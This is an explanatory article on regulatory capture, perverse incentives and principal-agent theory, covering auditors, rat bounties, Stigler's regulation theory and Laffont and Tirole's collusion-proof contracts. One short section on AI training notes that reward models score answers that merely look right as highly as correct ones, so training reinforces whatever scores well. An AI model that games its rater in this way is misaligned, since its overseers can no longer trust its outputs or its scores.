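# Capture and perverse incentives when an agent controls its principal's payoffs

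## Who checks, who pays and who can be made to lose

Capture occurs when oversight repeatedly serves the party under scrutiny, because of that party's influence, instead of the people the oversight exists to protect. It can happen to a company's auditor, a safety inspector, a board of directors or a government regulator. Bribery is the crudest cause, but more often the overseer comes to depend on the party under scrutiny for fees, a future job or a working life free of conflict. Economists treat capture as part of agency theory, the study of what goes wrong when one person relies on another to do something and cannot watch them do it.

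### Delegation

The principal is whoever the work should benefit, and the agent is whoever does it. In the basic situation described by Arrow (1984) in *The Economics of Agency*, the principal first sets a rule that ties the agent's fee to what the principal will be able to observe. The agent then chooses one of several actions, and the choice affects both parties.

These problems are hard because the principal doesn't know everything the agent knows. Arrow divides them into two kinds. With hidden action, the principal cannot see what the agent did. A patient, for example, cannot tell from the result how diligent the doctor was, because careful treatment sometimes fails and careless treatment sometimes works. With hidden information, the principal may see the action but not know whether it was the right one. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which factory managers know how much they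 could produce but keep quiet about it, since a higher quota would make their lives harder.

*Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) gives the standard accounting of the cost of keeping agents honest. The cost is the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on vouching for itself, and whatever loss remains after both.

An agent can also gain from the principal's ignorance. Arrow analyzes a monopoly utility that cannot tell its heavy users from its light ones. In a made-up example, a light user values a small package at 60 and a heavy user values it at 90. If the utility charges 60 for it, a heavy user can pass for a light one and gain 30. The utility can then charge heavy users at most 120 for a bigger package that is worth 150 to them, because at any higher price they would choose the small one. This gain of 30 is an information rent, the extra gain an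 agent keeps because the principal does not know what the agent knows.

Suppose the utility hires an overseer, someone who checks the agent for the principal, to find out who the heavy users are. (A principal who does the checking alone is its own overseer.) A heavy user loses 30 if the finding reaches the utility, so the most that user would pay for the overseer's silence is 30. This maximum is the agent's stake. A side payment is anything of value that the agent gives the overseer outside the contract the principal can see.

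### When the verdict moves the overseer's pay

Capture requires conditional payoff control, which is the agent's power to make the overseer's own gains and losses depend on how the overseer judges the agent. Affecting the principal's results is not enough, because every agent's work does that, including the work of a cook who costs the restaurant money by burning the dinner.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) gives the example of a worker who makes parts and an engineer who samples them, counts the faulty ones and reports to the owner. If the engineer earns a fixed salary whatever the report says, the engineer has no reason to lie, even though the worker's output matters a great deal to the owner. The engineer gains a reason to lie once the worker can secretly add to that salary. Economists have since built formal models of what it costs the owner to outbid the worker.

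Pay can also depend on the verdict when the agent has no say in it. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995) describes competency hearings for elderly and disabled people in Broward County, Florida. A court-appointed psychiatrist earned $325 for finding the person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Court-appointed attorneys earned $325 if their clients lost and $175 if they won. Of 598 proceedings that began and finished in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity.

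This is a perverse incentive, a reward that encourages people to work against its purpose. The people under examination controlled nobody's fee, so it is not capture by them. Kerr plainly thinks the fees explain the verdicts, and they may. But 570 out of 598 would also be unsurprising if families and officials mostly brought cases where the incapacity was real, and Kerr does not compare the result with that of a county that paid a flat fee.

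### Three places to apply the pressure

In the first case, an agent rewards an overseer who stands between it and the principal. One of Tirole's examples is a restaurant owner who relies on a maître d' to supervise the waiters. If a waiter gives the maître d' a share of his tips, the maître d' may report only good things about him to the owner.

Side payments are rarely made in cash, because cash is conspicuous. Tirole draws on the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly and a Paris accounting office tended to side with their workers. The workers could reward a foreman by keeping the shop calm, with no strikes and few complaints to the foreman's superiors. Tirole adds that defence contractors give jobs to civil servants they have dealt with. The government can see the job offer and still be unable to act on it, since the contractor can always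 say it hired the official for talent. No court will enforce such a bargain, so it depends mostly on the two sides expecting to deal with each other again.

A threatened loss can influence an evaluator just as a gift can. Kerr describes parents who sued a teacher over a C in mathematics. After six appeals and a year in court, the C still stood, but the school district had spent $8,500 defending it. That expense gives the next teacher with a borderline paper a reason to avoid a dispute.

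An agent can also influence the principal directly, without corrupting a go-between. A builder has taken out a family's old kitchen and half-fitted the new one when the owner notices that the tiles are crooked. If she complains, he may leave for another job, and she will have no working kitchen for a month. Or he may offer to put up some shelves for free if she signs off today. Either way, she approves the tiles knowing they are crooked. Most of the usual remedies work by giving the principal better information, so they fit this case poorly.

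Finally, an agent can influence the measurement by which the principal judges its own gains. In Kerr's example, the personnel staff who persuaded top management to adopt a new training programme are usually the ones who evaluate it, and they collect enthusiastic anecdotes. Management then believes it has gained, though nobody has paid or threatened it.

The same thing happened on a larger scale in colonial Hanoi. In April 1902 the French authorities, afraid of plague, offered a few cents for every rat's tail brought to a police station. The daily count rose from a few hundred to between 7,000 and 14,000, peaking above 20,000. For about three months, these figures made the campaign look successful to officials. The historian Michael Vann told the interviewer Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that residents were farming rats, cutting off the tails and letting the animals go to breed.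 Others smuggled rats in from the surrounding region.

### Training by reward and by human ratings

Developers of AI models use such measurements to shape the models' behaviour directly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes the score comes from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Where no such check exists, developers ask people to compare answers and choose the better one. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use it to score far more answers than people could read.

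In both procedures, the score depends on what the check or the rater registers as good, so an answer that looks right to the rater scores as high as one that is right. Training strengthens whatever scored well, so this matters even if the model doesn't want approval or plan anything.

### An auditor's sum

Company auditing follows the client-pays model, in which the party being checked chooses and pays its checker. The shareholders are the principal, the managers are the agent, and the auditor is the overseer. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of 100 a year from a client and discovers that the accounts are badly wrong. A truthful report has a 0.5 chance of losing the client, so it costs the auditor 50 on average. Approving the accounts has a 0.1 chance of being exposed as a lie, which would cost 200, so it costs 20 on average. The auditor is therefore 30 better off, on average, by lying.

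In general, an agent gains from lying whenever the chance of dismissal times the income at risk exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. Small changes in the scenario greatly change the result.

| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of lying | Cheaper course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client chooses and pays the auditor | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | 0.1 × 200 = 20 | Lying |
| The same, with five years of income at risk | 0.5 × 500 = 250 | 20 | Lying |
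| One year at risk, but exposure also loses ten other clients worth 100 each | 50 | 0.1 × 1,200 = 120 | Honesty |
| Client neither chooses nor pays the auditor | 0 | 20 | Honesty |

The middle two rows follow an argument that the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo made in 1981 and that Simunic and Stein (1986) retell in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. Audits get cheaper to perform as the auditor learns the client's business, so firms competing for a new client bid below cost in the first year and expect to earn the money back later. The auditor loses those later earnings if the client leaves, which gives the client leverage. But an auditor who cheats for one client risks losing all the others if the cheating is discovered, so DeAngelo expected large firms with many clients to be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were not convinced. They pointed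 out that nobody had shown the learning effect to be significant in auditing, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

Some evidence favours the counterweight. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that, among companies that might be in distress, larger clients were more likely to get a "going concern" report, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive. In a broader sample, larger clients also had smaller accruals, the accounting entries that give managers the most room to flatter their profits. If fear of losing fees governed auditors, they would go easiest on their biggest clients. The paper attributes both results to auditors' concern for their reputations. The 50 in the first row remains, but the results suggest that something often outweighs it for big clients.

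Under pooled payment, the client no longer chooses the auditor, and the auditor's fee comes from a common fund. The client can't dismiss the auditor, so a truthful report costs the auditor nothing, while a lie still costs 20. The advantage shifts from 30 in favour of lying to 20 in favour of honesty, even though the auditor is no more virtuous and lies are no more likely to be detected. To make honesty the better choice while leaving the client in control, a regulator would have to raise the chance of detection above 0.25 or the penalty above 500.

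The fix has two weaknesses. A client with a large enough stake can still offer a side payment, and in this example any amount over 20 is enough. The fix also requires an office to assign the auditors. If that office prefers good news and stops giving work to auditors who report bad news, the incentives in the first row of the table return, except that a different party dismisses the auditors.

### What would count as proof

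The auditor's calculation is theoretical. It shows which quantities matter and the direction of each one's effect, but not whether the chance of dismissal in a real market is 0.5 or 0.05. Arrow openly acknowledged how far practice departs from the models. For example, doctors' fees do not depend on how the patient fares, though the theory seems to recommend that they should. Professional ethics and reputation also provide much of the incentive that the models attribute to money. The table omits, for instance, the shame that would deter some auditors from lying.

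Experiments can supply the missing evidence of cause and effect. If Broward County had paid a randomly chosen half of its psychiatrists a flat fee, the difference between the two groups' verdicts would have shown how the extra $200 affected them. Researchers ran a similar trial with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But such trials cover only one place, one trade and whatever period the researchers could fund.

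Records of ratings, audits and inspections cover far more cases, but they mislead more easily. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that scholars have been too quick to infer capture from correlations. When large textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust, one economist inferred that they liked how it kept out newcomers. That may be so, but Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the difficulty of changing any American regulation, or public support for the rule could also explain the firms' silence. The collusion visible in records can also understate the damage because, as Tirole observes, organisations that expect collusion stop asking supervisors for the reports they would distort.

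Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for anyone who alleges that a regulator has been captured. The accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, demonstrate that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. They concede that this high standard will miss some real cases. The requirement to show intent fits industries with lobbyists better than it fits rat bounties and reward models, where a bad measure can favour the agent without anyone having set out to influence policy.

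Case inquiries are good at finding intent, because investigators can read letters and question witnesses. But even a very good letter may not show whether capture occurred. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president, Charles Perkins, against seeking repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the older such a commission gets, the more it will take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss point out that this line shows only that one interested lawyer expected the railroads to capture their regulator, though scholars have long quoted it as evidence that they did.

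## Theory: how an overseer is bought and what it costs to prevent it

In 1971, Stigler turned Olney's guess about the railroads into a general theory. He argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually acquires its regulation and that the rules then operate mainly for the industry's benefit.

A government can compel people, which no firm can do. An influential industry can use that power to get a subsidy, a ban on new competitors, a handicap for substitute products or a fixed price. Stigler thought most industries would rather have the ban than the subsidy, because a subsidy soon attracts new firms that share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, was created in 1938 and had not let in a single new trunk carrier by the time Stigler wrote.

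Voters put up with this because opposing the policy would take more effort than it is worth to them. By Stigler's figures, limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. That is about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people, which is too little to make most of them study oil policy, let alone organise against it. The refiners were few and had a great deal at stake, so they had good reason to organise. A politician who refuses favours to ten industries makes ten determined enemies, and won't win enough votes from the people those favours would have hurt to make up for it, because few of them know about the policies.

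Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. In the early 1930s, American states with shorter railway hauls, where trucks competed best with trains, set stricter weight limits for trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a load of 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. That rule is hard to explain except as protection for the railways, but the pattern across states could have another cause. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have both long railway hauls and less reason to fear heavy trucks. They add that the United States deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas within about a decade of Stigler's article, which fits poorly with a theory in which incumbents buy regulation to keep rivals out.

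Sam Peltzman, another economist, corrected this theory in 1976. As Carrigan and Coglianese summarise his argument, officials want political support from everyone who cares about a rule, so they rarely give an industry all it wants. For example, suppose a service costs nothing to provide and sells 10 − p units at a price of p. The industry's profit peaks at 25, when the price is 5. If an official holds the price to 4.5, profit falls by only 0.25, while consumers gain about 2.6. An official would choose 5 over 4.5 only if they cared very little about consumers.

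Peltzman later noted that rules with real public benefits can also protect incumbents. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts the example of the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. Large firms can afford to do this far more easily than small ones. An industry's gain from a rule is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that the rule hurt the public.

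Stigler ended by advising readers to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Neither Stigler nor Peltzman worked out what that would take, because in their accounts whoever supplies support simply gets influence. Dal Bó (2006), in *Regulatory Capture*, describes the next generation of models as opening the "black box" of influence. Those models include a principal who knows that someone may buy the overseer and sets everybody's pay accordingly.

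### How hidden money makes an overseer useless

Tirole describes a factory where an engineer checks a worker's parts for the owner. If the owner can see every payment between the engineer and the worker, a flat wage keeps the engineer honest. The owner then learns everything the engineer knows for only the cost of that wage, and can pay the worker according to the engineer's count of faulty parts.

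Now suppose the worker can secretly pay the engineer. If the owner docks the worker 10 when the engineer reports a bad batch, the worker will pay up to 10 for a clean report, and an engineer on a flat wage will accept any amount. The owner could offer the engineer a bonus of 4 for reporting a bad batch, but an honest report would still leave the pair 6 worse off, so they would agree on a bribe between 4 and 10.

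The owner could raise the offer to 12. Then the worker and engineer would together gain 2 from every bad batch, so the engineer could pay the worker to be careless. The Hanoi rat bounty created the same kind of incentive. In this example, Tirole concludes, hidden payments make the supervisor "completely useless", and a sensible owner wouldn't hire one at any wage.

Tirole doesn't claim this for every workplace. An owner who later learns about quality from another source, such as customers returning parts, can tie the engineer's pay to that information, which gives the engineer a reason to press the worker. In the extreme case, the owner sells the right to the profits to the engineer, who then bears the whole cost of any leniency. Few supervisors could afford this or would want the risk.

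The paper also explains some familiar features of large organisations as defences against these deals. Organisations move managers between departments before friendships can lead to such deals. They hire expensive consultants who know less than the insiders but won't stay long enough to collect favours. They give a supervisor a fixed sum to divide among subordinates, so that giving more to one means giving less to another. They also impose rigid rules, even where a foreman knows that the rule is wrong for the case at hand, because a foreman with no discretion has few favours to offer.

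Tirole's 1986 version is less bleak. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, explains that the supervisor in this version sometimes obtains proof of how productive the agent's conditions are, and can hide this proof but not fake it. Economists call such proof hard evidence, as opposed to soft information, which nobody can verify. With hard evidence, a large enough reward for disclosure does work, because payments don't change whether conditions are good or bad. But the supervisor's income then depends on the luck of finding proof, so the supervisor will want compensation for the risk. The more the supervisor dislikes risk, the more the principal loses.

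### A firm that can hide how efficient it is

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) applied the idea to a regulated monopoly. Congress is the principal, the firm is the agent, and a regulatory agency is the overseer. Congress collects the firm's revenue, covers its costs and also pays it a fee.

The firm's total cost is

C = (β − e)q

where q is output, β is the unit cost that the firm's technology allows, and e is the amount by which its managers bring that cost down through effort. Effort costs the managers ψ(e), which rises ever more steeply. An efficient firm has a low β and an inefficient one has a high β, and the gap between them is Δβ. The chance that the firm is efficient is ν. Congress sees the final cost but neither β nor e, so it can't tell a lazy firm with good technology from a hard-working firm with bad technology.

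As a made-up example, suppose output is always 2. The unit cost before any effort is 4 for an efficient firm and 5 for an inefficient one, so Δβ = 1. The two types are equally likely (ν = 1/2). Effort costs the managers ψ(e) = e²/2.

If Congress knew everything, it would ask both types for an effort of 2, because up to that level extra effort saves more on the two units of output than the managers must be paid for it. The inefficient firm would bring its unit cost down from 5 to 3, and Congress would pay it a fee of 2, just enough to compensate its managers for their effort.

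But Congress doesn't know which type it faces, and an efficient firm can pass for an inefficient one. It also delivers at a unit cost of 3, which takes an effort of only 1 and costs its managers 0.5. It collects the fee of 2 and keeps 1.5. In general, the efficient firm's information rent is

Φ(e) = ψ(e) − ψ(e − Δβ)

where e is the effort that Congress asks of the inefficient type. With these numbers, it works out to e − 1/2. To stop the efficient firm from pretending, Congress has to offer it a separate contract that pays at least this much extra.

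The efficient firm's rent depends on the contract meant for the inefficient firm, so Congress can shrink the rent by asking for less effort in that contract. If it asks for an effort of 1.8, the fee drops to 1.62. An efficient firm that takes this contract needs an effort of 0.8, which costs it 0.32, so it now keeps 1.3.

How far Congress should lower the inefficient firm's effort depends on how much it costs society to raise tax money. Laffont and Tirole assume that a dollar of revenue costs society 1 + λ dollars, because taxes discourage useful activity, and they put λ at about 0.3 for the United States. If λ = 1/4, a dollar of rent goes to the firm's owners, but raising it wastes 25 cents. A small reduction in the inefficient firm's effort from level e loses 1.25 × (2 − e) per unit of effort if the firm turns out to be inefficient, and saves 0.25 per unit if it turns out to be efficient.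 The two cases are equally likely, so the loss and the saving balance at e = 1.8. The efficient firm's effort stays at 2, because lowering it would not reduce the rent.

### Paying for bad news

Congress can also hire the agency to investigate. With probability p, here 1/2, the agency finds hard evidence of the firm's type. Otherwise it finds nothing and must report that.

If the agency proves that the firm is inefficient, nobody has a reason to suppress the proof, because an inefficient firm earns no rent either way. If the agency proves that the firm is efficient, the firm loses its whole rent, so that rent is its stake in suppressing the proof.

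Call the agency's minimum salary s*, and its salary when it proves the firm efficient s1. A firm that wants the proof to disappear must make up the difference, s1 − s*. Side payments are wasteful, though. A lavish dinner is worth less to an official than it costs, and cash may land both parties in court. Laffont and Tirole capture this with a friction, λf: the firm must spend 1 + λf dollars to give the agency one dollar's worth of benefit. The firm therefore has nothing to gain from buying silence if

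(1 + λf)(s1 − s*) ≥ Φ(e)

A contract that satisfies this condition is collusion-proof, meaning the overseer gains at least as much from honest reporting as the agent could pay it to lie. Laffont and Tirole prove that in their model Congress never does better by tolerating some bribery, because it costs more to give the agency the same benefit through a bribe than through a payment from Congress.

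Congress therefore pays the agency the smallest bonus necessary, Φ(e)/(1 + λf), for news that is bad for the firm. It doesn't need to pay extra for proof that the firm is inefficient or for a report that the agency found nothing.

The bonus also gives Congress a second reason to weaken the inefficient firm's contract. Lower effort already reduced the rent. Now it reduces the bonus as well, because the bonus only has to match what the firm could offer. The best effort for the inefficient type, when the agency has found nothing, satisfies

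ψ′(e) = q − [λ/(1 + λ)] × [(1 − p)ν + pν/(1 + λf)] / [(1 − p)(1 − ν)] × Φ′(e)

where ψ′ and Φ′ are the rates at which the managers' cost and the rent rise with effort. The first term in the second bracket stands for the rent that Congress pays when the agency finds nothing. The term with λf in it stands for the bonus. In the example, everything reduces to e = 2 − 0.2 × [1 + 1/(1 + λf)].

When λf = 1, half of every side payment is wasted. Effort then falls from 1.8 to 1.7, the rent falls to 1.2, and the bonus is 0.6. When λf = 0, effort is 1.6, and the rent and the bonus are both 1.1.

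A firm has a strong incentive to cut costs if it keeps most of what it saves, and a weak one if its costs are reimbursed. Fear of collusion pushes Congress towards reimbursement because that makes the agency cheaper to keep honest. An outsider who saw only the contract might mistake this for carelessness about waste.

In the example, Congress loses money in three ways that a fully informed Congress would avoid: the inefficient firm works too little, the efficient firm sometimes collects a rent, and the agency sometimes collects a bonus. With λf = 1, these losses are about 0.014, 0.075 and 0.038, or 0.127 in total, excluding the agency's basic salary. The total loss would be 0.175 without an agency and 0.0875 with an agency that nobody could bribe.

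| Friction on side payments (λf) | Inefficient firm's effort | Stake | Agency's bonus | Expected loss | Share of an unbribable agency's value that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.163 | 14% |
| 1 | 1.70 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.127 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.107 | 77% |
| 9 | 1.78 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 0.096 | 91% |
| No side payments possible | 1.80 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.088 | 100% |

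In the top row, nobody pays a bribe and every report is honest, yet Congress loses 86 per cent of the agency's potential value. This is why Laffont and Tirole call visible collusion the tip of an iceberg. Most of the damage comes from the bonuses and the contracts with weak incentives that are used to prevent collusion.

Shrinking the stake reduces the loss only slightly here. If Congress left the inefficient firm's effort at 1.8 and relied on the bonus alone, the loss with λf = 0 would be 0.169 instead of 0.163. Shrinking the stake helps much more when the agency is good at finding proof. If the agency finds it 80 per cent of the time, a bonus is often due, while the weakened contract applies only in the few cases where the agency finds nothing. Congress would then cut the inefficient firm's effort to 1.0, and the loss would drop from 0.165 to 0.125.

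### What separating the money buys

Most rules that stop an overseer from receiving income from the firm it oversees raise λf. A ban on gifts leaves the firm with less efficient ways to reward the overseer. A waiting period before an official may join the industry makes a promised job worth less, because the job or the manager who promised it may be gone by then. The firm wants the overseer's silence as much as before, but silence is more expensive to buy, so the principal can outbid the firm with a smaller bonus.

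Under the client-pays model, the client can use the overseer's fee as a bribe, so it needs no hidden channel and loses nothing in the transfer. Pooled payment prevents this, leaving the client with only jobs, gifts and favours to offer. Suppose the auditor from the earlier example faces an expected penalty of 20 for lying and receives a fee from a common fund. If side payments involve no loss, a client with a stake of 100 can easily cover the 20. If λf is above 4, giving the auditor 20 costs the client more than 100, so the bribe isn't worth paying.

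In the table, the first increase in friction saves the most. Going from no friction to λf = 1 recovers 41 per cent of the agency's potential value, while going from λf = 9 to a perfect barrier recovers only 9 per cent. These percentages are specific to the example, but the bonus is always the stake divided by 1 + λf, so each equal increase in λf saves less than the one before. This matters because barriers also have drawbacks. Laffont and Tirole note that restrictions on later employment are expensive where expertise is scarce. An agency whose staff may not leave for industry will find it harder to hire people who understand the industry.

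An efficient firm might welcome a barrier to side payments. When the agency finds nothing, the firm keeps a rent of 1.3 if side payments are impossible but only 1.1 if they are free, because Congress then has to reduce the firm's stake. Being able to bribe the agency therefore leaves the firm worse off even though it never does so, and it would give up that ability if Congress could be sure that it had.

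### Opponents who want the same silence

Laffont and Tirole show that an industry and its critics can fail badly to check each other's influence over an agency, even though they lobby it in opposite directions.

Suppose the firm's output causes pollution and Congress can now vary that output. Local residents suffer from the pollution but neither buy the product nor pay the taxes that support the firm. They can also offer the agency favours. If the agency proves that the firm is inefficient, Congress no longer has to worry that an efficient firm is posing as an inefficient one, so it can ask for full effort. That lowers the unit cost, which makes more output worthwhile and brings more pollution. The residents therefore want the agency to hide this proof, while the firm wants it to hide any proof that the firm is efficient. Congress now has to pay the agency a bonus for each kind of proof.

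Congress can reduce the residents' stake by lowering output when it has proof that the firm is inefficient and raising output when it has none, which narrows the gap between the two. But higher output makes every cut in unit cost more valuable, so Congress also asks the inefficient firm for more effort when it lacks proof, which raises the efficient firm's rent. The polluter therefore earns more when the residents are better organised. In the numerical example with λf = 1, raising output in the no-proof case from 2 to 2.1 would raise effort from 1.7 to 1.8 and the rent from 1.2 to 1.3.

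Customers have no such power in this model, however well they organise. They want high output, which requires an informed Congress, and an agency can only offer to withhold information. The residents would also lose their power if the question were how much cleaning equipment the firm should install, because good information would then lead to more cleaning and they would want Congress to have it. A lobby's influence over an overseer therefore depends on whether its members would gain from an uninformed principal, as well as on how rich or angry they are.

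Laffont and Tirole state that the polluter profits from its opponents only when Congress can't do without its product. If Congress can shut down an inefficient firm, an efficient one gains nothing by posing as inefficient, and the rent disappears. Strong pressure from the residents may then push Congress to adopt a policy of closing inefficient firms, which leaves the firm worse off.

Sometimes the best way to prevent capture is to remove the gain from it. Laffont and Tirole consider a monopoly that serves two groups of customers, one of which is cheaper to serve, though only the firm and its customers know which. If prices followed costs, the more expensive group would gain by paying the firm to lie about which group is which. When the cost difference is small, Congress does best to require the same price for everyone, which loses a little efficiency but leaves nobody with a reason to lie.

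### How far to trust the assumptions

Congress in this model wants only the public good, an assumption at odds with Stigler's view of politics. Laffont and Tirole admit that this is an oversimplification but defend it on three grounds. They describe it as a first step. They add that the "agency" could stand for a regulator together with the congressional committee that oversees it, with the rest of the legislature as the principal. Finally, they argue that the method would work just as well for a selfish Congress that wanted to control the outcome.

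The last defence is right that a selfish Congress would also pay for honest reports, but such a Congress would use them for its own ends. Laffont and Tirole themselves list campaign money to elected officials with power over an agency among the ways an industry influences that agency. Where a firm can do this, friction between firm and agency protects the public much less than the table suggests, because the firm can influence the people who write the agency's contract. A benevolent Congress also never benefits from limits on its own powers, so the model can't explain why a country might forbid its legislature to make certain payments or regulate certain matters.

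The model also treats a secret bargain as if a court would enforce it. Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort (2003) make the same assumption in *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* and point out that it gives an upper limit on what collusion can achieve. A real official who suppresses a report has only the firm's promise of a job in two years. This assumption therefore makes the model pessimistic, and a smaller bonus than the formula requires may often be enough.

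λf is a weak point too. Laffont and Tirole simply assume a value for it, and nobody can look up the friction on favours. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues object to this and derive the friction from something more basic, which is that the agent knows its own costs and the overseer has only a clue to them. An overseer who only half knows what the agent is hiding can't tell how much to ask for silence. If the overseer asks too much, some agents refuse, and if it asks too little, others get away cheaply. It is the same trouble that Congress has with the firm, one level down. In *A Theory of Supervision with Endogenous Transaction Costs*, the same three economists show that the best contract in such a setting matches the one from a simpler model with hard evidence and an assumed friction. That makes λf look less arbitrary, though no easier to measure.

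Laffont and Tirole's model also treats the amount the agency discovers as given, depending on the budget and not on how hard the agency searches. A bonus for bad news might make real investigators search harder, in which case the model understates the bonus's value.

### When the overseer can make things up

The assumption of hard evidence may be the most important one, because much oversight produces opinions without proof, such as an inspector's view that a kitchen is dirty or a supervisor's view that an employee lacks judgement.

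Bonuses for bad news become dangerous when an overseer can report problems that don't exist. Broward County paid its psychiatrists $200 more for finding a person incapacitated. This arrangement would resemble the contract that Laffont and Tirole recommend if incapacity came with proof that no one could forge. But incapacity is a matter of judgement, so the bonus rewards psychiatrists for finding it whether or not it is there.

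Later work has found that soft information is more useful than Tirole's first example suggests. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues prove that an overseer whose reports can't be verified is still worth hiring, provided that the agent knows some things the overseer doesn't. An overseer who knows nothing about the agent is useless, but so is one who knows everything, because the two can then bargain without friction and act as one. The principal does best with an overseer who knows part of what the agent knows, which is an argument for outside inspectors who understand the trade but not every detail of the plant.

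Whether an overseer's ability to forge findings matters depends on which lie would be profitable. *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* (Chiou, 2017) starts from a result that Sandeep Baliga published in 1999. Suppose a buyer normally pays a supplier enough to cover high costs, and pays less if an overseer reports that the supplier's costs are low. A low-cost supplier wants the overseer to keep quiet, which requires no forgery. So the buyer can do as well with an overseer who can invent findings as with one who can't.

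Chiou then reverses the arrangement. The buyer normally offers only enough to cover low costs and pays more if the overseer reports that costs are high. A low-cost supplier now wants a false report of high costs. If reports require proof, the supplier can't get a false one, and honest oversight costs the buyer nothing beyond the overseer's ordinary pay. Without that requirement, the buyer has to pay to prevent false reports. A doctor's note that excuses an employee from work raises the same problem. A safe rule of thumb would be to demand the strongest proof for the findings the agent wants.

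An overseer's ambition can either discourage or encourage collusion with the supplier. An overseer who hopes for a better job wants a reputation for discovering things. In Baliga's case, the discovery hurts the supplier, so ambition raises the bribe needed to keep the overseer silent. In Chiou's reversed case, the supplier gains from the discovery too, so both would benefit from a false one. Chiou finds that the buyer may then prefer to hide part of the overseer's record from future employers, even though this makes it harder for them to identify the best overseers.

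All of these results concern what the agent knows, whereas *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012) studies how hard the agent works. It also allows a form of corruption that Baliga leaves out. The overseer may take a bribe to hide the agent's laziness, or it may extort money from a diligent agent by threatening to report that the agent was lazy.

Angelucci and Russo find that when an overseer's findings come without proof, its value to the principal depends on when it is appointed. If the overseer arrives after the work is done, its report cannot change how hard the agent worked. It will make whichever report earns it the most, so the report is worthless to the principal. If the overseer arrives before the work begins, the principal can promise both it and the agent a reward if the project succeeds. The overseer then wants the agent to work hard, and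 it can bring that about only by credibly promising not to extort money later. When findings come with proof, the timing makes no difference. Early appointment also carries a risk that their model leaves out. Tirole warned that the longer the overseer and the agent work together, the easier it becomes for them to do each other favours.

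## Theory: influence through threats, dependence and direct control of payoffs

In the bargains described so far, the agent gives the overseer something. Often it doesn't have to, because a principal who knows much less than the agent will usually approve what the agent proposes.

### Approval without knowledge

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A company's owner can have formal authority over every project but real authority over only a few.

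In their model, a principal and an agent investigate several projects that look identical at first. The principal learns what the projects are worth with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by working harder. The principal's favourite project is worth B to her. The agent's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how well their interests agree. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither will pick one without knowing what it is worth.

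If the principal learns the facts, she chooses her own favourite. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because αB is better than nothing. Before the cost of her own effort, she expects to gain

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The agent gets his way in a share (1 − E)e of cases, even though she could overrule him every time.

Checking more can leave the principal worse off, because the agent has less reason to investigate if she is likely to overrule him. As a made-up example, let B be 10 and α be 0.6, and suppose the agent's effort e equals 1 − E. If she never looks into the projects, he always finds one and she gets 6. If she learned the facts a fifth of the time and he worked as hard as before, she would get 6.8. But his effort falls to 0.8, so she gets only 5.84. She has to be informed more than a third of the time to do better than by never looking.

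The main trade-off in Aghion and Tirole's model is that leaving the agent alone encourages his initiative but reduces the principal's control. She can't just promise to leave him alone, because once he has done the work she gains by checking it. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a well-run firm gives its managers more subordinates than they can properly supervise. Subordinates can count on an overloaded manager not to interfere much, but they wouldn't believe a manager who promised to spend the time on leisure instead of checking their work.

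Aghion and Tirole's argument for limited monitoring applies to a search for good projects. They accept that more monitoring makes the agent behave better when everyone knows in advance what would count as wrongdoing, as with embezzlement or tax evasion. Their argument therefore doesn't extend to auditors looking for fraud.

Urgency, profit-sharing and withholding information also increase an agent's real authority. A principal with little time will make only a cursory check. For example, company directors who first see the annual report when it is finished usually have to approve it. Profit-sharing makes the agent work harder and leaves the principal with less reason to check. An agent whose interests are far from the principal's does better to withhold information that would make the principal's own investigation easier.

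A principal who approves a project worth 6 to her because she knows of nothing better is acting sensibly and has not been captured. The danger is that an agent who controls her information or her deadlines can decide how often she is in that position. This influence is also hard to observe from outside. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they warn that subordinates don't make proposals they expect to be overruled.

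### Threats

An overseer who knows that the agent is in the wrong may still give way if objecting would hurt the overseer. *Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) models politicians who want to be re-elected and would always choose the right policy if left alone. When an interest group can harass them, they choose it only in some circumstances. Honest and able leaders may therefore adopt bad policies, so a bad decision is poor evidence that the person who made it is corrupt.

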